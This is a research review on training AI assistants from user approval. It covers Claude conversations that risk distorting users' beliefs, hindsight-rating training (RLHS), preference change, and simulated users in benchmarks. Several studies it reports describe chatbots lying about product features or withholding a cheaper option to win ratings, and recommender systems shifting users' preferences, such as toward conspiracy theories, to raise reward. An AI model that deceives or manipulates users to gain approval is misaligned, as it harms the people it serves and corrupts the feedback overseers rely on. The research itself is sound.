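If approval is a risky training signal, we would expect users to sometimes approve of conversations that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in users' conversations with Claude. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following her, tell her whether she is a good person, or write all her messages to her boyfriend.

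The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for all three kinds of risk, including moderate cases, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

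To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each group of conversations, they calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs up.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
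| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements or taken actions she didn't endorse | Substantially lower |

People who showed signs of having adopted a false belief generally didn't know it was false, so it isn't surprising that they approved. The low ratings in the last row are also unsurprising, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up. A user who regretted sending a message but never came back to say so would not have been in this group, and any thumbs up she had given earlier would still count as approval.

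Sharma and colleagues caution that nobody rated the answers Claude could have given instead. A user who gave a thumbs up to a ready-made message might have been just as happy with questions that helped her write her own. People who ask for personal advice may also give more generous ratings whatever they hear, although the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area. Users chose whether to rate, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can put a mild case in the flagged group by rating it moderate.

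The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. Newer models may have caused some of the increase, but the people giving ratings may also have changed. For instance, as assistants make fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations could make up more of the ratings even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

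Approval of this kind doesn't necessarily carry over into the trained model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best replies. The chosen replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. This reward model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies, whereas raw thumbs data might have encouraged them.

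### Rating advice after the consequences

The users who regretted their messages had learned how the advice turned out, which a rating given on the spot leaves out. A *hindsight rating* is a rating a user gives once she knows the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training assistants on such ratings, using simulated consequences so that nobody has to suffer real ones.

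Their argument rests on a distinction between two estimates of *U*, the value a user gets from what she does after the conversation:

*foresight value = average U, given what the user believes after the conversation*

*hindsight value = average U, given a model of the world that the conversation has not influenced*

The conversation affects what she does in both cases. It affects how well she expects things to turn out only in the first case, where the assistant therefore has a reason to raise her hopes.

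Liang and colleagues tested the idea on a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask. The score for her decision, which the researchers call true utility, follows a simple rule:

- If she buys nothing, *U* = 0.
- If she buys a product without the feature, *U* = −1.
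- If she buys a product with the feature, *U* is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest chatbot tells her that the cheapest set has 8K, and she buys it, 95% sure this is true. When she rates the conversation, the foresight value of her purchase is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a lie that training on hindsight ratings would penalize.

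As the argument predicts, satisfaction rose and true utility fell while the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings. The table shows the results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Trained on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

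A customer who bought nothing would score 0. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left its customers far worse off than if they had bought nothing, even though they were almost perfectly satisfied with it. Hindsight training did much better, but its score of 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale as soon as they had decided what to do. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this decision to measure regret.

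| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants at first rated the two chatbots equally good. After they learned one fact about their purchase, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point. The purchases were imaginary and the researchers had told participants what to want, but these conditions also made it possible to check the ratings against a correct answer.

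### Are simulated outcomes enough?

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate. A chatbot's reply can't change what the simulator predicts for a given purchase, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. The third row of the training results supports their argument, because true utility was still positive when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes less accurately than the larger one.

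But a chatbot can take advantage of an error without causing it. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts that everyone who takes an online course will find a good job. A chatbot that recommended the course to everybody would get excellent hindsight ratings in training, but real students would be disappointed. The shopping task gave the simulator little chance to make such mistakes, because it only had to work out whether a product met a stated requirement. Predicting what will happen if someone leaves her husband is much harder, and nobody has a list of features to check the prediction against.

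The training feedback was simulated too, with a language model playing the customer who chose between two chatbots. To check the model's choices, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of about 75% could also produce that result.

Even in hindsight, users may not know what alternatives they had. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight told her that the $950 model was the only one. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so she would have had no reason to complain unless somebody showed her that she could have saved $180. Under the researchers' rule, the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues also trained a version that did show the full information,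 but in most real situations nobody has that information.

Some consequences take years to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees the first *N* steps after a decision, what she hasn't seen can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

*γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)*

Here *r_max* and *r_min* are the best and worst possible rewards in one step, and *γ* is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *γ* is 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Waiting longer therefore makes the rating more reliable, as long as the user understands the consequences correctly. Many of Claude's users who had acted on false beliefs did not understand them correctly. Some had lost money or ended relationships, yet most still held the beliefs.

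The proof also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, as the shoppers' did. A shopper who needs 8K resolution still needs it when she opens the box. But suppose a tutor persuades a pupil to give up history for physics, and ten years later she is a contented physicist who finds history dull. She knows the consequences of the advice and would rate it highly in hindsight, but her rating would rest on preferences that the advice helped to form. Another ten years of hindsight wouldn't show how her life looks by the preferences she had before.

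## Whose judgement counts when a user's preferences have changed?

Let Nora be the pupil whose tutor persuaded her to give up history for physics. At sixteen she can have one of two AI tutors. Tutor A would deepen her love of history and she would become a historian, while Tutor B would win her over to physics and she would become a physicist. Both careers would go well. Suppose we could also measure, without error, how highly she would value each life out of 10.

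| Who is judging | Life as a historian (tutor A) | Life as a physicist (tutor B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nora at sixteen | 7 | 5 |
| Nora at twenty-six, after tutor A | 8 | 3 |
| Nora at twenty-six, after tutor B | 4 | 9 |

If we ask Nora afterwards, tutor A passes by 8 to 3 and tutor B passes by 9 to 4. An A/B test on many such pupils would favour B, whose pupils report 9 instead of 8. But the extra point comes from comparing people with different values, and the historians would still say that they have the better life. None of the figures is a mistake, so we can't choose between the tutors by measuring more. Someone has to decide which version of Nora's judgement counts.

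### The later self

Governments face the same difficulty when they *nudge* people, which means steering a choice by how they present it while leaving every option open. Enrolling everyone in a pension plan but letting anyone leave is a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives examples where this standard works well. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor's text messages help him do what he already wanted. Ted wants to give up smoking, and graphic warnings on the packet finally get him to stop. Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health plan is the default, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Sunstein concedes that the standard can't choose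 between these two defaults, though it would rule out a default she ended up disliking. To choose between them, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

A school could try this for Nora by seeing what pupils choose after good teachers have taught them both subjects. If nine in ten chose history, that would be some evidence for tutor A. But the pupils who chose physics may also be right, and Nora may be like them.

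The economist Robert Sugden objects that, outside cases like Ted's, the standard relies on hidden preferences that people may not have, which makes it plainly paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler accept a mild paternalism about means. A satnav is paternalistic in this sense because it picks the route, though the driver picks the destination. The reply works for a film service that helps Ruth find the family dramas she loves, but not for tutor B, which changed the goal itself.

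Imagining a better-informed Nora does not help either. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) interprets the standard as what people would say afterwards if they had all the evidence, unlimited time and no lapses in reasoning. That would expose a tutor who had lied about what physicists do. But a physicist could know everything about her own life and the alternative, and still prefer her own.

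Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust some later approval. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when a person unintentionally comes to want less of what she can't have. He contrasts this with deliberately trying to change one's desires. If tutor B had stopped offering history, Nora's low score for the historian's life might reflect an adaptive preference. Offering her good history lessons again would be a fair test. If she turned them down, we would still have to decide how much weight to give her 9 and her 4. Adaptive preferences aren't always mistakes. Someone who can't have children and builds a life she loves without them has no obvious reason to return to her old values.

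People asked afterwards may also regret whichever option they chose. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, by which the novel would have been good, and will wish she had written it.

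### The earlier self

At sixteen, Nora favours tutor A by 7 to 5, and this is her only judgement that neither tutor has influenced. People sometimes want their present values to bind them later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. It is at least plausible that she should keep her promise.

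But few people would say that a man should retrain as a train driver because he longed to be one at six. The nobleman was defending a moral ideal, with other people's welfare at stake, while the boy's wish concerned only his own life, which he knew very little about.

Nora is in a similar position, because she has never been a physicist. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* when it changes someone's core preferences and teaches her what it is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. In Paul's best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire, and all your friends who have done it recommend it. Their approval is weak evidence that you should, because becoming vampires gave them a taste for the life, and your own distaste is weak evidence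 that you shouldn't, because you have never tried it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that Sunstein's standard gives no unique answer in such cases, because people might be happy either way.

Paul suggests giving weight to discovery. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul as arguing that there is "revelation" in living with the preferences our choices give us, even when those choices bring hardship. Valuing discovery might lead Nora to choose physics as the less familiar life, but it might also lead her to become a vampire.

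### Combining the two selves

We could require the user's approval both before and after using the system. Tutor A would pass, because Nora prefers history at sixteen and still prefers it after ten years with A. Tutor B would fail because it would not have Nora's approval at sixteen. This rule is attractive because it prevents a system from passing by relying only on approval it has produced itself.

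Pettigrew has a counterexample. He imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child, who would value the two lives as follows.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

He prefers being a parent both before and after adopting, so adoption passes the test. But adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. If he didn't adopt, he would keep his old preferences and have only a slight regret. An assistant could affect a lonely user in a similar way. She might want the assistant before she starts using it and refuse to give it up afterwards, yet come to value her life much less, whether or not she keeps using it.

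Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's selves at different times like the citizens of a state and take a weighted average of their scores. For a choice that affects one present and one future self, the formula is

*value of a life = w × present self's score + (1 − w) × score from the future self who would live it*

With *w* at three-quarters, parenthood scores 99 and life without a child scores 120, so adoption now fails. For Nora at sixteen, the same weight gives history 7.25 and physics 6. Physics scores higher only if *w* is below one-third. At one-quarter, for example, physics scores 8 and history 7.75.

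The result therefore depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew argues that we owe some weight to each of our selves, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and perhaps more to a future self whom the decision will affect heavily. Beyond that, Nora may give less weight to a physicist she doesn't recognise herself in. But most people have never set such weights, and an outsider would have to guess them. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is doubtful even if we can measure each self's preferences perfectly.

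If a system inspires enough devotion, a user's later preferences can also outweigh the earlier ones. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man values life without a child at 12 and parenthood at 8, but after adopting he would value parenthood at 128. Pettigrew first says that a government nudge towards adoption seems illegitimate here. But his formula gives parenthood 38 and life without a child 12, so he concludes that the nudge is legitimate. That may be right about parenthood, but any future value above 24 would have been enough, and a company might find it easier to make people adore its product than to build one they already want.

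### The self without the system

Another candidate is the Nora who would have existed with neither tutor. The work on forecasting preference shifts from logs used a baseline of this kind, which includes the changes that come with growing up but excludes any the system caused.

But suppose most of Nora's friends take science, and without a tutor she would have followed them. At twenty-six she would score physics 6 and history 5, so this rule favours tutor B. At a school where her friends took history, it might favour tutor A. Her friends' choices of subject seem a poor reason to give the Nora without a tutor authority over the others. In real life, a user without the system would also be influenced by advertising and the other apps on her phone.

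### How the user wants to change

Nora may also have views about her own preferences. She might prefer history but wish she found science less dull. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would change him in that way. Franklin and colleagues call such wishes *meta-preferences*. If Nora wants to become fonder of science, tutor B gives her a change she wanted. Judging the tutor by her meta-preferences respects her judgement at sixteen without holding her to the tastes she had then.

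It also allows education and friendship, which a rule against changing people would forbid. Tutor A would break such a rule too, since it raises Nora's score for history from 7 to 8 and lowers her score for physics from 5 to 3. Schools have always tried to change what pupils care about. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) trace the view that moral education should shape desire through habit back to Aristotle. A friend who takes you to your first opera may change what you want for the rest of your life without wronging you.

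Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how a person can rationally work towards values she doesn't yet have. Someone who takes a class on classical music may find much of the music boring. She goes because she suspects there is something in it worth loving, and she takes her boredom as a sign that she still has something to learn. In Callard's account, this takes gradual effort, and the student learns more about the value as she comes to share it, so she doesn't have to leap into the unknown like the new vampire. A recommender designed to help her would sometimes have to play music she would currently rate poorly.

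Meta-preferences can't settle every case. A system could first make Nora wish she were a scientist and then fulfil that wish. Some people's meta-preferences are also weak, and Franklin and colleagues warn that weak meta-preferences shouldn't automatically override strong ordinary preferences. Many good changes are also ones people didn't seek, as when a friend makes a teenager less selfish.

People also have preferences about how their preferences form. Franklin and colleagues cite the argument that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because the person can't correctly understand the reasons for what she wants. If tutor B won Nora over by letting her try some experiments, she could learn this later and have no complaint. If the tutor had quietly made her history lessons dull, both the sixteen-year-old and the physicist might object to the method, even though the physicist is glad of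 the result. An evaluator may therefore find it easier to reconcile Nora's earlier and later judgements about a tutor's methods than those about careers.

### A reward that changes with the user

Two years after the work on forecasting preference shifts, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the general problem into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Engineers usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function *R* gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add the user's *cognitive state*, *θ*, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The system's action can change both:

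*next s and next θ are drawn from T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*

A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* gives each of the user's cognitive states, θ, its own reward function, *R_θ(s, a, s′)*, so one action can have several scores. If one way of behaving is best by every reward function the user could come to have, there is no conflict. Otherwise the designer has to choose which cognitive states' scores to add up.

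In their main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing them.

| Who is judging | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system runs for ten steps and adds up the reward Bob experiences at each one. Leaving him alone gives 100 in total. Showing him conspiracies gives -100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

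We could instead learn Bob's reward function at the start and use it throughout. Showing him conspiracy theories would then score −1,000, so the system wouldn't do it. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and if he recovered, it would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. A system could have this effect if it models someone's preferences once and then optimizes for them over long conversations.

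Judging a system by a user's starting preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that served only his original ambition would persuade him to write poetry and keep him writing even after he came to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows the best behaviour under each when Bob starts as he is now and Derek is not yet a poet.

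| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The user at the end, for every step | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start, for every step | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as he would have been without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
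| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how he develops | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The present user, for the next step only | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, whom the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version must like the result at least as much as doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone |

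Final reward gives the system the most freedom to manipulate the user, because it can ignore everything the user thought before the end. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary training on human ratings, where people judge an answer after reading it. Flattery can increase the reward even when there is only one step.

Myopic reward removes the incentive to make the user easier to please later, but the system can still influence the user. Clickbait scores well now and loses the user's trust later, and a system that looks one step ahead will choose it whenever it works. A longer view can reveal that loss, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. With Bob, though, a longer view favors influence from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user who can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change would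 be higher than any the unchanged user could get, a system that adds up real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change.

Constrained real-time reward protects both men by forbidding the system to change how they develop. In most of the examples, the system's only option is then to do nothing, and a tutor under this rule couldn't make a pupil curious.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD. It permits influence only if every possible version of the user would accept it, and among the permitted policies it excludes any that could be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. For Nora, the result depends on how she would rate her life without a tutor. If every version of her rated it 2, both tutors would pass, since even the historian gives physics a 3 and the physicist gives history a 4. If every version rated it 5, those scores would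 rule out both tutors. Nora would then get no tutor, although either one would have led to a life she rated 8 or higher.

A privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of the user, but the mathematics can't determine which version is right. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates now, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The reward values in her example are exactly the same as in Bob's. Any formula that uses only those values must treat the two alike, so if it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

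These toy examples, with invented rewards, prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. The reward functions also cannot directly express meta-preferences. Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to be a conspiracy theorist. A model that recorded such wishes might distinguish the two cases.

### Bounded influence

Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as normal and propose to limit its size. Their rule compares the user's path with the system to a baseline path:

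*D(t) = distance between the average θ at time t with the system and the average θ at time t on the baseline path*

The total of *D(t)* over the whole period must stay within a budget, and *D(t)* must never exceed a cap. For Nora, suppose *θ* is just her score for life as a physicist, the budget is 4 and the cap is 2.

| Age | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | Total distance from tutor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
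| With tutor B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | |
| Baseline: no tutor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Baseline: a good human physics teacher | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

B exceeds both limits when the baseline is no tutor, but passes easily when the baseline is a human teacher. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. That is sensible, but it brings back the question the rule was supposed to help answer, because we choose a good teacher as the baseline only if we already approve of what good teachers do to their pupils.

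They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when the existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. The distance has no direction, so an assistant that helped someone lose her taste for gambling could use up as much of its budget as one that gave it to her. Because the rule adds up the distance at every step, a lasting improvement keeps using the budget for as long as it lasts. Because the rule compares averages, it could miss a system that made half its users more interested in physics and the other half less interested.

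Some of Kanwal and Tran's other rules could be used alongside this one. One requires that the user endorse the whole path, judging by the preferences she has at the end, and both of Nora's tutors would pass it. Another requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences. That rule is more useful here, because an evaluator can check whether tutor B exaggerated physicists' salaries without deciding which version of Nora's preferences should count.

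The choice of baseline matters most when the company makes it. A film service could use last year's version of its own recommender as the baseline. If each new version moved users' tastes a little further than the one before, every release could stay within its budget for preference change, yet after ten releases those tastes could have moved up to ten times as far as the budget allows for one.

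## Can simulated users replace real ones in tests?

A *simulated user* is a program that plays the part of a user in a test, today usually a language model with instructions about whom to play. An evaluator can copy it, reset it and read its preferences from a file. This lets her test two systems on the same simulated user, whereas Nora can't grow up twice, once with each tutor. The evaluator can also run six months of conversations in an afternoon, and no users drop out.

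### Building a simulated user

The evaluator starts with a persona, such as a retired man who shops for electronics and trusts familiar brands. She adds a list of preferences, which the assistant never sees. For *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 preferences for 100 synthetic people. They avoided obvious ones, such as a dislike of fast food, because an assistant could satisfy those using common sense.

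A script determines when each preference comes up. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the simulated user has instructions for how to behave and how to react when a reply goes against its preference, but it never states that preference. The scripts in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) run for weeks or months, and a user might gradually lose interest in a favourite film director over that time. The evaluator then checks whether the assistant has kept track of the change.

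A simulated user also needs a scoring rule. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but Guo and colleagues suspect that models can often find the right answer by spotting the odd one out. If a user hates seafood and three of the four suggested restaurants serve nothing else, even an assistant that remembers nothing about the user can pick out the fourth. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores were typically closer to chance.

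### A change of preferences part-way through

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested whether an AI agent can revise what it has learned about someone. In one setting, the agent did household tasks for 40 simulated users, such as fetching a favourite drink. In the other, it shopped for 20. The test had four phases, each with 30 household tasks or 45 shopping tasks per user:

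1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns each user's preferences from feedback.
2. It does new tasks for the same users without feedback.
3. The researchers swap each user's preferences for new ones, such as Sprite instead of Coke, and repeat the first phase's tasks with feedback.
4. The agent does new tasks for the changed users, again without feedback.

In the shopping tasks, a user accepted a product only if every feature was acceptable, and the wrong options typically had one unacceptable feature. A fixed rule scored the agent's choices, so the tests didn't need a language model to judge whether the user was satisfied.

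The researchers compared four versions of the agent. One had no memory. The others could ask questions before acting, receive corrections after a mistake, or both. The table shows the share of tasks each version got right in the second and fourth phases.

| Agent | Household, old preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, old preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
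| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the preferences changed in the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory. Once it had recorded that someone liked Coke, it didn't ask again. In the shopping tasks the same agent improved after the change, so an outdated memory isn't always this harmful. The agent with no memory also did better on the new household preferences than on the old ones. It couldn't have learned anything, so the new preferences were presumably easier to guess. Comparing agents within a column is therefore safer than comparing columns.

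Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on how many mistakes the combined agent should make. Suppose a user's preferences change *K* times over *T* tasks, and a share *γ* of the tasks are ambiguous. On each ambiguous task the agent asks *k* questions, and each answer divides the remaining possibilities by *m*. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes is at most

*K + γ × T × m^(−k)*

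The first term allows one mistake after each change, before the user corrects the agent. The second covers ambiguous tasks where the questions didn't resolve the ambiguity. With 1,000 tasks, a fifth of them ambiguous, three changes, and two questions that each divide the possibilities by four, the formula gives 3 + 200/16, or 15.5 mistakes. The user changes her mind *K* times whatever the agent does.

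### Tracking a change or causing one

Most of these benchmarks script changes in users' preferences in advance. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives 480 synthetic users sudden changes, gradual ones and switches back and forth. In a benchmark from *PreCoMem* (2026), an attitude reverses over hundreds of turns, and the only clues are behaviours such as how the user responds to invitations. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) uses a model to write the changes into each user's history. Guo and colleagues also prepare the whole history in advance, so the assistant under test can't have influenced any of it.

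*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) simulates daily life in more detail. Each of its 120 simulated users goes through ten events, each with a time, place and weather, and the user's mood responds to what the assistant says. In the tests, assistants handled stated requests much better than unstated ones. GPT-5, for example, scored 76.9 out of 100 for fulfilling stated requests and 48.9 for unstated ones. But the users' long-term preferences stay fixed.

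In Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model of changing users, a user's next state of mind depends partly on what the system does. In these tests, the user's lasting preferences depend on the script instead, so the tests can show whether a system tracks a change in those preferences, but not whether it would cause one.

Suppose a simulated user, Ruth, is scripted to start liking heist films in April. One film service waits for evidence of the change and updates its profile of her in May. Another has filled her homepage with heist films since January, and it scores badly until April because the script doesn't let recommendations change her taste. The real Ruth might have started liking heist films by March because she kept seeing them. The second service's profile of her would then have been accurate, and a test of how well services track users' tastes would have given it full marks for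 predicting a taste it had created.

Fixed preferences have the advantage of preventing rater contamination, since the assistant can't change the list in the file. But the evaluator has to score against that list, because the assistant might sway the language model that plays the user.

Real participants don't come with such a list of preferences. *CAPTURE* also includes a study of 40 people over two to three weeks, in which only what the participants said could count as evidence of their preferences. This rule stops the assistant from treating its own suggestions as the user's wishes. But if the assistant persuaded someone to prefer trains to planes and she then said so, her statement would count. At the end of the session, she would probably label the preference as genuine, and the label would be correct because she would by then prefer trains.

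*Dynamic Evaluation Framework for Personalized and Trustworthy Agents* (Shah, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated users whose preferences "evolve over successive interactions". An agent helps a user plan one trip and later a second, and the evaluator checks whether the agent learned from the first. But the paper's procedures only extract preferences, find items and rank them. None of these steps changes the user, so they would not capture the agent's influence. *HorizonBench* (2026) takes a useful step by using preference changes with known causes, but such a design could reveal a system's influence only if the system were one of the possible causes.

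Researchers have built simulated users that a system can change. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system, for example, users' tastes drifted towards whatever was convenient. But the results of such simulations depend on the rule the researchers wrote for how people change.

Better rules for simulated users would need evidence from real people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a month of daily conversations with an AI. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the share who preferred to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to other topics, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for their different starting points. A simulated user with a fixed script would have ended the month with the same preference in either group.

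With a rule based on such findings, an evaluator could make two copies of each simulated user, give the assistant to only one, and compare them. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people make in one fixed situation when their preferences are hard to observe directly. If 60% of the copies with the assistant took a personal problem to an AI, against 35% of those without it, and there were enough copies to average out chance, the assistant caused the 25-point difference. No study of real people can isolate a cause this cleanly, but the result would be realistic only to the extent that the rule is.

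### Comparisons with real people

Tests of tracking also depend on simulated users behaving like people. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile the person had written two years earlier. In one version it ranked the models after holding its own conversations with them, and in the other after reading the person's conversations. The table shows how often it picked the person's favourite and how closely its rankings matched the person's, measured by Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect match).

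| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The simulated users were much better at predicting the group than individuals. Their overall scores for the four models correlated with people's at 0.98 or 0.99, although a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models. In the half of the simulation where they read people's conversations, they put the top two models in the wrong order. Comparing these two models isolated the effect of personalization, because one had learned from each participant's own preferences and the other from everyone's preferences pooled together. People rated the individually trained model 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale. Outdated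 profiles probably don't explain the poor individual predictions, since 92% of participants said that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still applied.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report better agreement in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing from nine assistants, then repeated the tasks with simulated users. With simple instructions, the simulation produced ratings whose rank correlation with people's was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. Adding a detailed profile of each user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

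These correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, which hides most individual disagreement. The researchers also extracted the profiles from the same conversations the simulation was meant to reproduce. An evaluator testing a new assistant wouldn't have those conversations, so she should expect a lower correlation.

Simulated users also tend to be too easy to serve. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The AI agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer their details at once. When GPT-5.1 filled in the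 satisfaction survey, it gave higher scores than people did for how human-like the agent was and for willingness to use it again.

The researchers combined behaviour, success rates and survey answers into an index out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. But the people were also role-playing. None of them needed to change a flight, and real customers might be even less patient.

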